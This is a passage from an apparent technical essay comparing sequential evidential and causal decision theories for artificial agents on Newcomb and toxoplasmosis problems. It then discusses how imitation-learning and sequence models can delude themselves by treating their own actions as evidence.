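and the SCDT agent goes to the doctor. (SCDT's tendency to act like EDT when consequences are delayed plays no part here, because the illness arrives in the percept right after the petting.)

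| | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Skip the doctor, don't pet | −4.29 | −3.55 | −5 |
| Skip the doctor, pet | −6.07 | −6.89 | −4.4 |

The disagreement depends on the fee. An SPEDT agent would pay up to 3.55 for the treatment, an SAEDT agent up to 4.29 and an SCDT agent up to 4.4. The fee of 4 is between the first two limits, so only the SPEDT agent refuses.

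### What the empty actions do

SPEDT's decision depends on the empty actions. The game tree in Everitt and colleagues shows no choice after immediate illness. If an agent that falls ill at once has nothing left to do, its history automatically agrees with the plan. An infected agent that skips the doctor then follows the plan with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and a healthy one with probability 0.8. Following the plan is then slight evidence of infection, because a healthy agent always meets a kitten and so always has an opportunity to deviate.

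The probability of infection given the plan becomes 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.8) = 21/41, or about 0.51. Since the illness reduces utility by 10 and the agent gains none from petting, skipping the doctor is worth −210/41, or about −5.12. The SPEDT agent would then see the doctor, as the other agents do.

With the two empty actions, an infected agent follows the plan with probability only 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44. Half of the agents that immediately fall ill count as having deviated from the plan, because they took the empty action that the plan does not specify. Under SPEDT, illness is therefore less likely and the doctor is not worth the fee.

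Everitt and colleagues explain the result differently. They say the agent updates on the fact that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, and that this makes infection less likely. That inference would be sensible, but it does not quite match the formula, because the event π′ concerns what the agent actually does. It therefore contains no information about how an agent that fell ill at once would have treated a kitten.

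A model could represent that information by including the agent's decision rule as a variable, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their mechanised graphs. Suppose that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have the rule of leaving kittens alone. An agent that conditions on having this rule assigns the infection a probability of 0.2 before it meets any kitten, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. The same story therefore gives three different values for skipping:

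| What the agent conditions on | Probability of infection | Value of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Its rule for kittens | 0.20 | −2 |
| Its actions agreeing with the plan, with empty actions | 0.35 | −3.55 |
| Its actions agreeing with the plan, with no choice after illness | 0.51 | −5.12 |

The paper's verbal explanation matches the first row, but its definition gives the second or third row, depending on how the modeler fills in a step where nothing happens.

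### The case for conditioning on the policy

Everitt and colleagues summarize the two theories as updating on "what I do next" and on "the kind of agent I am". The main argument for SPEDT is that SAEDT leaves out information the agent already has. By the time the agent evaluates its first action, it has worked out what it will do later in every situation. If its next action can be evidence about a hidden fact, then an action it has already settled on for the following step presumably can be too. Wyeth and Hutter make this criticism of their own joint AIXI, which they call "somewhat short-sighted" because it plans ahead without conditioning on its intended decisions.

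In the doctor example, this leads SAEDT to break the rule that a Bayesian's present belief should equal the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it expects to have later. An agent that knew it would become more optimistic tomorrow could become more optimistic today. After deciding to skip the doctor, the SAEDT agent assigns the infection probability 0.5. It expects a 0.4 chance of falling ill at once, which would make it certain of the infection. Otherwise, it expects to leave a kitten alone and then assign the infection probability 1/21. These later beliefs average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/21 = 3/7, or about 0.43. The agent can foresee that its belief will fall on average, but it does not lower the belief in advance.

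SPEDT avoids this mismatch. With the empty actions, the agent's belief in the infection given its plan is 11/31, and its later beliefs also average 10/31 × 1 + 21/31 × 1/21 = 11/31. The same holds in general because SPEDT's percept predictions at successive steps multiply to the probability of the whole percept sequence, given that the agent follows the policy. SPEDT's value for a policy is therefore the total utility the agent should expect on learning that its actions will agree with that policy, which is the original idea of EDT applied to a policy instead of a single action.

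SAEDT's predictions do not combine in this way because each conditions on a different set of actions. Its value for skipping the doctor corresponds to a 3/7 probability of illness, which matches neither its belief of 0.5 at the first step nor the probability of infection given its plan.

### The case for conditioning on the next action

SAEDT predicts each percept only from earlier events, while SPEDT also uses later actions, which may depend on that percept. Everitt and colleagues therefore call SPEDT's prediction "atemporal", and point out that most of the situations the plan covers will never occur.

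SPEDT can use evidence unrelated to hidden traits. When the model contains only one hidden state, SAEDT and SCDT agree, but SPEDT may still disagree with both, because percepts influence later actions, and those actions can be evidence about the percepts. A person who learns that she will carry an umbrella tomorrow has reason to expect rain. It is less clear that she has such a reason if she learns only that she plans to carry one if it rains.

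Because SPEDT's predictions depend on later actions, they also do not form a chronological model. Wyeth and Hutter report that an older alternative to AIXI's mixture, which can be read as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance, is not chronological either.

Recent work on universal agents has used SAEDT. Meulemans and colleagues choose it over CDT because it allows agents to cooperate in ways that CDT does not, and because it fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. The first reason would also apply to SPEDT, but they set SPEDT aside because it is less closely related to current prediction models and hard to formalize in their setting. The difficulty is that their agents plan over an infinite future, where the event that an agent follows its policy typically has probability zero.

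These reasons of convenience matter to anyone building such an agent, though they do not resolve the objection that SAEDT leaves out evidence. A model trained to predict the next percept from the history and the next action provides SAEDT's probabilities directly. For SPEDT, the agent must also calculate how likely it is to follow its plan after each possible percept, which can require looking ahead to the end of its life.

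### Could an agent plan away the rain?

Using later actions as evidence seems to allow cheating. Everitt and colleagues ask whether an SPEDT agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains.

Suppose that rain has probability 0.5, and that in any weather the model expects the agent to walk home with probability 0.99 and to hop home with probability 0.01. The agent plans to hop if it rains and to walk if it stays dry. The two ways of following this plan have probabilities

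- rain and hopping: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005
- dry weather and walking: 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

Given that the agent follows the plan, the probability of rain is 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. This is low only because the agent would probably fail to carry out the plan in the rain. Hopping itself is not evidence of dry weather in this model, since the agent hops equally often in rain and in dry weather.

Everitt and colleagues reply that most such policies are not time-consistent. If it does rain, hopping will usually not be the best action, so the agent will walk. SPEDT only recommends time-consistent policies, which rules out the plan to hop. This is true even if hopping is only slightly worse than walking, however much the agent wants to avoid rain, because hopping can't prevent rain that has already started.

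The reply works whenever the improbable action is worse than an alternative, but not when the two tie. If hopping and walking are equally good, the agent has no reason to abandon a plan to hop. The plan to hop and the plan to walk are then both time consistent, and the plan to hop has the higher value at the start if the agent dislikes rain.

The doctor example already contains such a tie, since both empty actions are worth zero. Leike and Everitt give them equal probabilities, so it makes no difference which one the agent plans to take. Suppose instead that the model gives one a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.99. If the agent plans to take the rare one after falling ill, the weight of immediate illness drops to 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, while the weight of a kitten stays at 0.42. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −0.57, compared with about −5.10 if the agent plans to take the common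 one. Whether the agent sees a doctor therefore depends on which empty action it plans to take. A tie-breaking rule could exclude the plan to take the rare one, but the definition of SPEDT doesn't contain such a rule.

The reply also doesn't cover cases where the improbable action is the best one. Suppose the agent has laundry on the line. Covering it lowers utility by 2, and rain lowers utility by 10 if the laundry is uncovered. After seeing the weather, the agent decides whether to take an umbrella, which is the best choice in the rain and a nuisance otherwise. But the model describes the agent as forgetful, assigning probability 0.1 to its taking the umbrella if it rains and 0.9 to its leaving the umbrella at home if it stays dry.

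The agent plans to take the umbrella exactly when it rains, and this plan is time-consistent. The probability of rain given the plan is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

so the SPEDT agent expects to lose only 1 unit by leaving the laundry uncovered, and does not cover it. SAEDT and SCDT keep the probability of rain at 0.5, expect to lose 5, and cover the laundry. The SPEDT agent has not tried to influence the weather. It has reached its conclusion from a sensible plan and a model that doubts it will follow that plan.

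These distortions shrink as the model gets better at predicting the agent. If the model assigns probability at least 0.99 to the agent following its plan after every percept, the weights for different percepts are nearly equal, and SPEDT's predictions are almost the same as SAEDT's. But this also removes most of the extra evidence that SPEDT was meant to use. An agent that is almost certain to leave a kitten alone, whether or not the agent is infected, learns almost nothing about the parasite from its plan to do so.

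## Paying to commit, looking in the box, and what counts as winning

SAEDT and SPEDT prescribe different actions in the doctor example, but the same actions in two extended versions of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues. In one version the agent can sign a contract before the game, and in the other it can look into the opaque box before choosing. In both, SCDT prescribes different behavior from the two evidential theories.

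### A contract against taking both boxes

The agent may pay 300,000 dollars to sign a contract that fines it 2,000 dollars if it later takes both boxes. The predictor makes its forecast afterwards and always predicts one-boxing if the agent has signed. If the agent refuses, it plays the usual game, with an even prior and an error rate of 1%.

For an agent that has signed, the opaque box is certain to be full. Taking one box then pays 1,000,000 dollars and taking both pays 1,001,000 − 2,000 = 999,000. After subtracting the price of the contract, the values are:

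| Policy | SAEDT and SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse to sign. They would take one box anyway, so the contract would only remove the 1% chance of an empty box. Removing it is worth 10,000 dollars to them, and they would sign if the contract cost less.

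An SCDT agent prefers to sign. If it refuses to sign, it will take both boxes, which it values at $501,000. Once it has signed, the fine for taking both boxes exceeds the $1,000 in the transparent box, so the agent takes only one box, as planned.

SCDT signs only because the prediction comes after the signing. If the predictor had already filled the box or left it empty, signing would cost the agent 300,000 dollars, plus the 1,000 it would then give up, for no gain.

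In the formal model, no arrow may lead into the hidden state, so signing can't change it. To model this set-up, Everitt and colleagues make the payout after signing the same in both states. The state then amounts to what the predictor would forecast if the agent refused to sign.

### Should the agent still have an even prior?

SCDT's choice also depends on the probability x it assigns to the box being full if it refuses. Refusing and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000, so the agent signs only if x is below 0.699. Everitt and colleagues set x to 0.5, which is odd for an agent that can work out in advance that it will take both boxes.

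Suppose the agent thinks that, without the contract, it will take one box with probability p. Given the predictor's error rate, the probability of a full box should be

0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, so the even prior suits an agent that has no idea what it will do. An agent that is sure it will take both boxes should put the probability at 0.01. To reach 0.699, an agent would have to think it had about a 70% chance of taking one box, and an SCDT agent has no reason to think so.

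SCDT's definition doesn't allow this correction. It treats planned actions as interventions, so a plan to take both boxes is no evidence about the forecast. Here the agent is deciding about a contract and will choose boxes later, so one can't defend the definition by saying that an agent shouldn't predict a choice it is still making.

SCDT signs if the contract costs less than 999,000 − 1,000,000x dollars, which is 499,000 with the even prior and 989,000 with the corrected one. The correction therefore changes the decision only at prices between these two, and at 300,000 the agent signs either way. At 600,000, an agent with the even prior refuses and expects to get 501,000. But if the predictor is as accurate about this agent as about others, such agents get 11,000 on average, when they could have had 400,000 by signing.

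*When to take one box, when to take two* points out that a causal decision theorist will become less confident that the box is full as she comes closer to taking both. In the one-shot problem, this doesn't change what she should do, because two-boxing is better at every prior. If she is also offered a contract, her best choice depends on how confident she is that the box is full.

### Looking into the box

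In the other version there is no contract, and looking is free. The agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box, then takes one box or both. If it looks, its second choice can depend on what it sees, which makes six policies:

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
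| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

Under SPEDT, looking and then taking one box has a value of 990,000 because the agent conditions on its later action before predicting what it will see. In the model, an agent with a full box takes one box 99% of the time even after looking, and an agent with an empty box does so 1% of the time. Given that it will take one box, the agent should therefore expect to see that the box is full.

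But it would not carry out this plan. Once it has seen the money, it learns nothing more about the box from its choice, as MacDermott and colleagues also note. Taking both boxes then pays 1,000 dollars more, and the same is true if it has seen an empty box. The only time-consistent policy that starts with looking is to take both boxes, which SPEDT values at 11,000.

So both evidential agents leave the box closed. SAEDT would pay up to 489,000 dollars to avoid looking, and SPEDT up to 979,000. Ordinarily, free information can't make an agent worse off by its own estimate, since it can always ignore the information. The evidential agents can't rely on that here because they know they would act on what they saw. SCDT is indifferent, because it takes both boxes whether it looks or not.

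The last two policies are somewhat hard to reconcile with the idea of a predictor. *When to take one box, when to take two* observes that no forecast can be correct for someone who takes one box only when it is empty, and that every forecast is correct for someone who takes one box only when it is full. The model still gives both policies the same value because it assigns equal probability to a full and an empty box under each policy.

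AIXI may also have a reason not to look. Suppose it is certain of a program in which the content of the box matches its choice. If it looks first, the chronological condition prevents what it sees from depending on its later choice, so the program must determine the content in some other way. If the program shows a full box half the time, looking and then taking both boxes is worth 501,000 dollars on average, while taking one box without looking is worth 1,000,000. AIXI would leave the box closed because it believes that looking would stop its choice from affecting the content. The matches in earlier rounds give AIXI no evidence about what it would see if it looked, so its decision about looking depends on its prior weights.

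### Paying to learn what the predictor knows

*When to take one box, when to take two* discusses a similar case that the philosopher John Pollock used to argue against one-boxing. In this case, the predictor relies on a gene, and you can pay 500 dollars for a test that reveals which variant you have. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that you should take both boxes after either result. He concluded that you should also take both without the test, and that paying for it would be a waste.

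Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so different choices can be rational before and after it. Assuming that only causal knowledge matters would beg the question against EDT. This seems to me a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, though it doesn't make avoiding the test look any more sensible.

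*When to take one box, when to take two* raises the same issue for a lesion that causes cancer and also affects which decision rule people use. It suggests that EDT would pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result, and calls this clearly irrational. Whether EDT would pay depends on what the agent believes beforehand. In the one-shot toxoplasmosis problem, an agent that learned whether it was infected would pet the kitten either way. If it puts its chance of infection at 0.5 before the test, the test is worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4. Not petting without a test is worth −2, so the agent would avoid the test. But an agent that already counts its tendency not to pet as evidence would put the chance at 0.2. The test is then worth 0.2 × (−9) + 0.8 × 1 = −1, and the agent would pay up to 1 unit for it. SAEDT and SPEDT, as Everitt and colleagues define them, both avoid the test.

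### Five problems and three theories

Everitt and colleagues implemented the three theories and compared them on five problems:

| Problem | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with precommitment | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
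| Toxoplasmosis | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Sequential toxoplasmosis | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

(In the last row, an agent that sees the doctor never meets a kitten. The entry gives what it would do if it had stayed at home and met one.)

They propose judging the theories by "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility, however crazy the decision looks. By this standard they favor petting the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers end up richer. They conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer, because SCDT does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do badly in the toxoplasmosis problems.

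In Newcomb with looking, they count an agent as winning if it is indifferent to looking and takes one box. None of the three theories recommends this. To win, an agent would have to take one box even after seeing that it was empty, which theories that choose a policy before seeing any evidence can recommend.

### More utility than whom?

Which choice gets "the most utility" depends on what we compare. Everitt and colleagues seem to judge Newcomb's problem by comparing agents who made different choices. The same comparison in the toxoplasmosis problem favors leaving the kitten alone. Petting the kitten wins only if we hold the presence of the parasite fixed, but holding the box's contents fixed in Newcomb's problem favors taking both boxes. If we use the same comparison in both one-shot problems, the same theory gives the better answer in both.

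One comparison does support both of their verdicts. Imagine assigning decision theories to agents at random, and suppose that the predictor can detect the assigned theory with a 1% error rate, while the parasite stays equally common in every group. By my calculation, the averages are:

- Newcomb's problem, with or without looking: 990,000 for the evidential agents and 11,000 for SCDT
- Newcomb with precommitment: 990,000 for the evidential agents and 700,000 for SCDT
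- toxoplasmosis: −5 for the evidential agents and −4 for SCDT
- sequential toxoplasmosis: −4 for SAEDT and SCDT, and −5 for SPEDT

SAEDT therefore ties with SCDT in the sequential toxoplasmosis problem. Its reluctance to pet kittens does not reduce its utility there, because it has already gone to the doctor.

Sjölander, whose policymaker compares theories this way, proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if the agents' beliefs are accurate and the theory affects their utility only through their actions. The toxoplasmosis problem fits these conditions. Newcomb's problem fits them if the predictor uses only age, sex and education, but not if it can detect the agents' theory, for instance from body language or neural activity. So we can't say which theory wins in Newcomb's problem without specifying how the predictor works.

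### Rewarding a disposition

When told that one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists typically reply that the million is a reward for being the sort of person who takes one box, and that the choice itself only determines whether one also gets the 1,000 dollars. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, an essay critical of this reply, has an imaginary two-boxer say that it isn't her fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions, and that it is now too late for her to do anything about it.

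Schwarz compares this to a dinner where people known to endorse CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people known to endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats better, but that isn't evidence that CDT is correct. He argues that comparing results is relevant only when everyone faces the same choice. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that rational people can be recognized by how much wealth they create in the long run, which may differ from how much they have.

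*When to take one box, when to take two* gives an example in which everyone has the same opportunity. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population and fills every opaque box if most people would take one box. Participants know that 80% of them will make the same choice, but they don't know which one. If they consider themselves typical, they should treat their own choice as evidence about the majority's, so EDT values one-boxing at 800,000 dollars and two-boxing at 201,000. But the opaque boxes in any such population are either all full or all empty, so the two-boxers leave with 1,000 dollars more than the one-boxers. The causal agents therefore do better than the evidential agents in their population, even though they expect to receive less.

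The contract makes the causal reply look more awkward. Before the prediction, SCDT agrees that a disposition to take one box is worth having and pays 300,000 dollars for it, while the evidential agents have it for free. A causal decision theorist can answer that SCDT is buying a real effect on the forecast for well below its value, and that it isn't irrational to be unable to get something for free. She can add that the evidential agents would pay even more to keep a box closed.

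### The evidential reply

Defenders of EDT don't accept that one-boxers are merely lucky in their opportunities. They point out that in Newcomb's problem, the agent knows before choosing that one-boxers will probably find the million. They argue that if the agent can foresee that people who reason as it does will end up poor, it has a reason to reason differently. Causal decision theorists answer that the agent can no longer affect what is in the box, and from there the two sides mostly repeat themselves.

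Ahmed has a more specific reply. Causal decision theorists tell one-boxers that they could have done better by taking both boxes, whatever the forecast was. He describes a two-stage problem in which the same is true of a causal agent. The opaque box holds 100 dollars if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. After taking one box or both, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and betting that it was wrong wins 75 or loses 25. The total payoffs are:

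| Choices | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, a causal agent will bet "right" at the second stage, whichever boxes it took. But making the opposite choice of boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid 50 dollars more under either forecast. Ahmed accepts that an evidential agent is open to the same criticism. He argues that the criticism can't be a reason to prefer CDT.

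*When to take one box, when to take two* responds that no ordinary predictor could set up this problem, because the causal agent's first choice may depend on its own changing guess about the prediction. The objection seems weaker against a sequential theory such as SCDT, because an SCDT agent settles on a definite choice. The agent counts its first choice as evidence when it plans the bet. If the predictor is 80% accurate, the agent values taking one box and betting "right" at 0.8 × 125 − 0.2 × 75 = 85 dollars, compared with 25 dollars for taking both and betting "right". It therefore prefers the first plan, though it could still have had 50 dollars more.

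EDT also faces arguments from poverty. Wells describes a problem in which, he argues, evidential agents end up poorer than causal agents with the same opportunities. According to *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, his example can be turned into four different decision problems, and evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, presents another case, involving choices over time, in which EDT predictably does worse. He concludes only that for almost any two theories, someone can devise a problem in which one does better on average. If he is right, a list of five problems can show where each theory loses, but the final score depends on which problems are on the list.

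### If the predictor runs a simulation

The dispute changes if the predictor works by simulating the agent in detail. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that nearly perfect prediction of people would require this, and that a person facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and cares about what the original receives. If she is the original, taking one box costs 1,000 dollars. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put 1,000,000 dollars in the box. By causal reasoning, one-boxing is better by

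0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars

A causal decision theorist then takes one box and gets the large prize, as other one-boxers do. The paper therefore recommends, on causal grounds, one-boxing when the predictor simulates people and two-boxing when it relies on statistics about them. The argument works only if the simulation has experiences of its own and cares about the original. A causal agent certain of being the original would still take both boxes.

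### Choosing an action and designing an agent

*On Functional Decision Theory* separates two questions that people can confuse when they talk about "winning". The first is which action is rational for an agent in a given situation. The second is which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent that will face many situations, including some that depend on what others know about its rule. Someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box does better by taking both boxes, even if an engineer would have had good reason to build an agent that takes one.

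Everitt and colleagues write about designing artificial agents, so their criterion makes most sense as an answer to the engineer's question. Even then, no rule wins everywhere. If an engineer expected somebody to punish agents for following a particular theory, it would be better to build in a different one. An engineer can also change what the agent cares about. *On Functional Decision Theory* suggests building a causal agent that cares about others, which would cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma because it wants the twin to do well. That agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the essay considers this a minor drawback, since such predictors almost never exist in a world like ours.

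## When an agent's own action is evidence and when it misleads

Philosophers mostly use thought experiments to argue about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence. In one case from machine learning, a program that does this makes a clear mistake, and treating the action as an intervention instead corrects it.

Sequence models, of which language models are the best known, predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work can predict the expert's next action. An engineer can then turn the model into an agent by having it carry out the actions it predicts. Ortega and colleagues show that this approach can fail even when the model predicts the expert perfectly.

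### The prize and the frog

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The hidden state θ (theta) is the number of the prize box, and both values have probability 0.5. An expert learns θ and always opens the prize box. The training records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not θ.

The model predicts the expert correctly. It assigns probability one half to the expert opening each box, and probability one to the expert finding the prize once a box has been opened.

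Now an agent uses the model to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability 0.5. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ=1 | a=1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The agent is now certain of the prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain that the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If the agent intervenes on its choice instead, its belief about θ stays where it was:

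P(prize | do(a=1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is correct because an agent that picks at random finds a frog half the time. If the prize is worth 100 dollars, a hint about its location is worth up to 50 dollars, but the deluded agent would pay nothing for one because it is falsely certain.

### The factor that the intervention removes

Once the agent has also seen the content o of the box, the two methods give these beliefs about the hidden state:

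Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ,a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a|θ′) P(o|θ′,a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o|θ,a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o|θ′,a)

Both sums run over all values θ′ of the hidden state. The intervention removes only P(a|θ), the probability of the action in each state. The result has the form of AIXI's update rule.

If the agent opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula puts all the probability on box 2. The first formula becomes 0/0, because in the expert's records nobody who opens box 1 finds a frog.

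### Acting over many steps

An agent that imitates the expert for several steps should draw its next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ)

Past actions enter this rule as interventions and past observations as ordinary conditions. If θ stays fixed throughout, the rule is equal to

Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, history) P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ)

where the sum runs over θ. The first factor is what the expert would do if θ were the true state. The second is the agent's belief about θ. To calculate it, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability that θ gives each past observation, and leaves out the probabilities of its past actions.

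The agent can follow this rule without computing the sum. It draws one value of θ at random from its current beliefs and acts as the expert would if that value were true. After the next observation, it updates its beliefs and draws again. Ortega and colleagues note that this procedure, called Thompson sampling, leads to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

They compare conditioning and intervening on a row of five levers. The best lever pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. It should become less confident that lever 3 is the best, and under intervention its probability for lever 3 falls from 0.2 to 0.08. Under conditioning, the imitator also treats its own pull as evidence, which favors lever 3 by six to one, while the missing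 payout counts against it by only three to one. The probability therefore rises to 0.33, and another failed pull of lever 3 would raise it further.

Of the three conditioning runs in the paper, two settled on a bad lever. All three intervening runs ended mostly on the best one. (The printed runs probably used a more decisive expert. With the stated figures, an imitator never picks any lever with probability above 0.6, yet one run repeats the same lever 18 times in a row.)

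The sequential rule supports AIXI's way of learning more than SCDT's, because SCDT conditions on past actions. If an SCDT agent used the expert's action probabilities as its own, and the box took an extra step to open, the agent would be certain of the prize as soon as it had chosen.

### Why the agent needs the causal structure

As with the trapdoor in Newcomb's problem, the joint probabilities alone don't determine what an intervention would do. If an assistant put the prize in whichever box the expert had picked, the joint probabilities would be the same, but P(prize | do(a)) would be 1.

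A further difficulty arises when a model is trained only on actions and observations. Such a model learns that the prize always follows the choice, but it doesn't include θ, so it has no separate factor P(a|θ) to delete.

Ortega and colleagues solve this by changing the training. The agent practices while an expert who knows θ watches. At each step the agent predicts the expert's action, then draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's action probabilities toward the expert's action. The algorithm also adjusts the agent's predictions of observations toward what really happened. In the prize example, the agent keeps finding frogs and learns to expect the prize with probability 0.5.

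This method needs an expert who can answer questions during training. If the agent has only recordings, it may open box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, and the recording doesn't show what was in box 2. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 is no substitute, because the prize was in a different place that time. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, and Ortega and colleagues leave the problem open.

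Conditioning on the action is harmless when the action adds no information about hidden facts beyond what is already in the history, as in chess. In the prize example, a label on the right box would be enough to make it harmless. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical domains, because the observations are informative enough to serve the same purpose as the label.

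### The expert's habits and the agent's own

This looks like strong support for CDT, since intervening gives the right answer and conditioning the wrong one. But the conditioning agent also has a false belief about itself. Its figures for P(a|θ) describe an expert who knows where the prize is. The agent doesn't know this, so it picks box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is. With its own figures, conditioning gives

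P(θ=1 | a=1) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

An evidential agent reaches the right answer without treating its action as an intervention if it has a correct self-model, meaning accurate probabilities for its own actions in each hidden state.

An agent can learn a misleading model from experience. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a stock trader who secretly knows which way a price will move and so profits from every trade. A model trained on the trader's record, without the secret information, predicts a profit from either buying or selling.

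In their notation, o is what the trader secretly observes, π(a|o) is the trader's policy and τ(s|a,o) is the true probability of the outcome s. The model's prediction after training is

Σₒ τ(s|a,o) P(o) × π(a|o) / P(a)

The ratio π(a|o) / P(a) reflects what the trader knows about o. When the model chooses the trades, its actions are independent of o, so the ratio is 1 in the records of those trades. A model retrained on these records learns Σₒ τ(s|a,o) P(o), which is also the distribution of s under an intervention on a.

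Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text would only confirm its delusions. The two results are compatible because the trading records contain real losses, whereas text that a model wrote may contain nothing to correct the model.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The experts in the training games knew the whole code, but the model could learn only the first ten settings because the last five changed from game to game. The model therefore expected the lock to open once it had flipped the last switches, as if it had known the code. Retraining the model on its own games cut the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18 on a standard measure, but raised its success rate only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

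An action can also be good evidence when the self-model is correct. Suppose the agent glimpses the boxes well enough to choose correctly 70% of the time, but its history doesn't record the glimpse. The prize is then in the chosen box with probability 0.7. Conditioning on the action gives this probability, while intervening on it still gives 0.5. Removing P(a|θ) therefore loses information when the self-model is right, although it protects the agent when the self-model is wrong.

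### Mistaking one's own move for somebody else's

Douglas and colleagues also describe a model that draws wrong conclusions about its own later behavior. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the training games come from players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win.

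Suppose the model chooses the moves it expects from a winner. It starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although after a first diamond it would play diamonds to the end. It treats the first diamond as evidence that the player is random. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on toward the best strategy.

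### Self-delusion in language models

A language model's words are actions too, and they become part of the text it uses to predict the next ones. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". In the human text it learned from, writers who name an author usually know who it is. The model may therefore continue as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

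Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured a related effect. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them add one word's number to a running total in each turn. To separate the effect of past mistakes from the effect of a long text, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with transcripts containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the transcript contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long error-free transcripts, but past errors still made them less accurate.

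The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at solving the task instead of continuing the text plausibly. Alternatively, they may start each turn afresh because the transcript omits their earlier reasoning.

This is only partly the same problem as the prize and the frog. The models could see the full list of numbers, so no fact about the task was hidden. If they inferred anything from the errors, it was presumably what kind of author makes such errors.

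Later work on imitation also studies hidden common causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) links Ortega and colleagues' problem to a mistake self-driving cars can make. A dashboard light comes on when a human driver brakes, and a car trained on the recordings may learn to brake because the light is on. A hazard on the road is the hidden cause of both the light and the driver's braking. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a gust of wind moves a compass needle and also makes an expert turn, so an imitator that can't detect the wind learns to follow the needle. The misleading signal in this second example is an observation, so treating past actions as interventions would not be enough to remove it.

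### A correlation that survives self-knowledge

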